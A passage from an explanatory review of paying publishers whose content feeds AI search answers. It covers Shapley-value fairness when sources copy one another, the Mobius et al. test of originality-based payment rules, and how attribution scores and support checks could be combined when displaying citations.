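| Cluster Shapley, medium groups | 0.16 | 17% | 38% |
| Cluster Shapley, small groups | 0.09 | 12% | 60% |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan conclude that simple rules are highly unfair, citing the 158% figure for equal payment. That figure probably comes mostly from reviews with values near zero, where even a small overpayment is a huge percentage of the value. In absolute terms, equal payment was slightly more accurate than payment by relevance. Cluster Shapley is clearly better than both, but even the cheapest setting shown costs about ten cents per question, which is a lot for a search engine.

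### Is Shapley fairness right when sources copy one another?

If two sellers offer identical data, each has a Shapley value of half the total. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that a seller who adds one copy of her own data gets two thirds, although the buyer gains nothing. If she held nine of ten identical entries, she would get 90%. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves more generally that a seller never loses by duplicating a source if sources add less when more of the others are present and exact copies add nothing. In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), copying raised one party's combined Shapley value and lowered the honest party's, but a different value function removed the advantage.

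These three papers are about markets for training data, but the same arithmetic applies to retrieved articles, and MaxShapley's value function meets the conditions of the 2020 proof. Each of many similar documents gets a small Shapley value, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue discourages redundancy, but an owner of several such documents receives the sum of their values. Cluster Shapley has the same weakness, because an owner with a larger share of a group's documents earns a larger share of the group's value.

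Banzhaf values only partly solve the problem. If a fact is worth 4 and two publishers each have one copy, each copy has a value of 2. If one publisher adds a second copy, each of the three copies has a value of 1. That publisher's total stays at 2 while the other's falls to 1, so a platform that pays in proportion to the scores would still give the publisher with two copies two thirds of the payment. A better remedy is to treat each publisher as one source and keep or remove all its documents together, although this doesn't stop someone from republishing the same text under another name.

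Ablation cannot always distinguish an original article from a copy. Suppose a newspaper spends months on an investigation and another site rewrites the story an hour later. If both articles are in the context and either would have been enough for the answer, removing either one has the same effect. Symmetry then requires equal payment, although many people would say the newspaper deserves more.

Mobius and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, propose recording this information before anyone asks a question. A language model splits news articles into separate facts and comments, merges those that match, and stores which publishers carried each one and when. They then compare payment rules by imagining a reader who goes through the articles in some order and pays for whatever is new. If the order is random, all publishers that carried a fact receive equal payment, whereas if it is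 chronological, only the first is paid. A third rule keeps the random order but treats an incomplete answer as worth little or nothing, which rewards publishers whose facts nobody else has.

They tested these rules on answers to 1,974 searches about the 2026 war between the US and Iran:

| | Among articles retrieved for the answer | In the whole news index |
|---|---|---|
| Cited items with only one publisher | 86.2% | 27.2% |
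| Average number of publishers per item | 1.23 | 22.4 |

When the calculation used only the retrieved articles, all three rules gave nearly the same payments, because most of the copying could not be seen in those articles alone. When it used the whole index, established outlets with large newsrooms received 41.9% of the money under equal payment. They received 46.3% to 49.6% if only the first publisher was paid, depending on how publication times were handled.

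Mobius and colleagues describe all three rules as versions of the Shapley value, but a chronological order violates symmetry, since two identical articles then earn different amounts. It also shifts payment from small publishers to a few large originators. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide money among sources that contribute different things. When sources copy one another, someone first has to decide whether originality deserves payment, because that can't be determined from attribution scores.

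### Showing citations to readers

A reader who sees a sentence highlighted next to a statement will probably assume that the sentence supports it. A high ContextCite score means only that keeping the sentence made the model more likely to write the statement. It doesn't show that the sentence is true, that the model read it correctly, or that its publisher was the first to report the fact. Nor does a low score rule out support. A display therefore needs a separate check of whether the passage supports the statement, and the two results together are more informative than either one:

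| | The passage supports the statement | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it makes the statement much less likely | The model probably took the information from here | The model may have misread it |
| Removing it changes little | The model may already know this, or another passage repeats it | The passage is probably irrelevant, unless it acts through earlier text in the response |

Perturbation adds most to ordinary citations in the top right cell. The experiments with ContextCite are encouraging about this use, but a language model did the checking, so they don't show how many more errors a person would catch. A display could also report the actual change in probability when the cited passage is removed, instead of a score estimated from other ablations.
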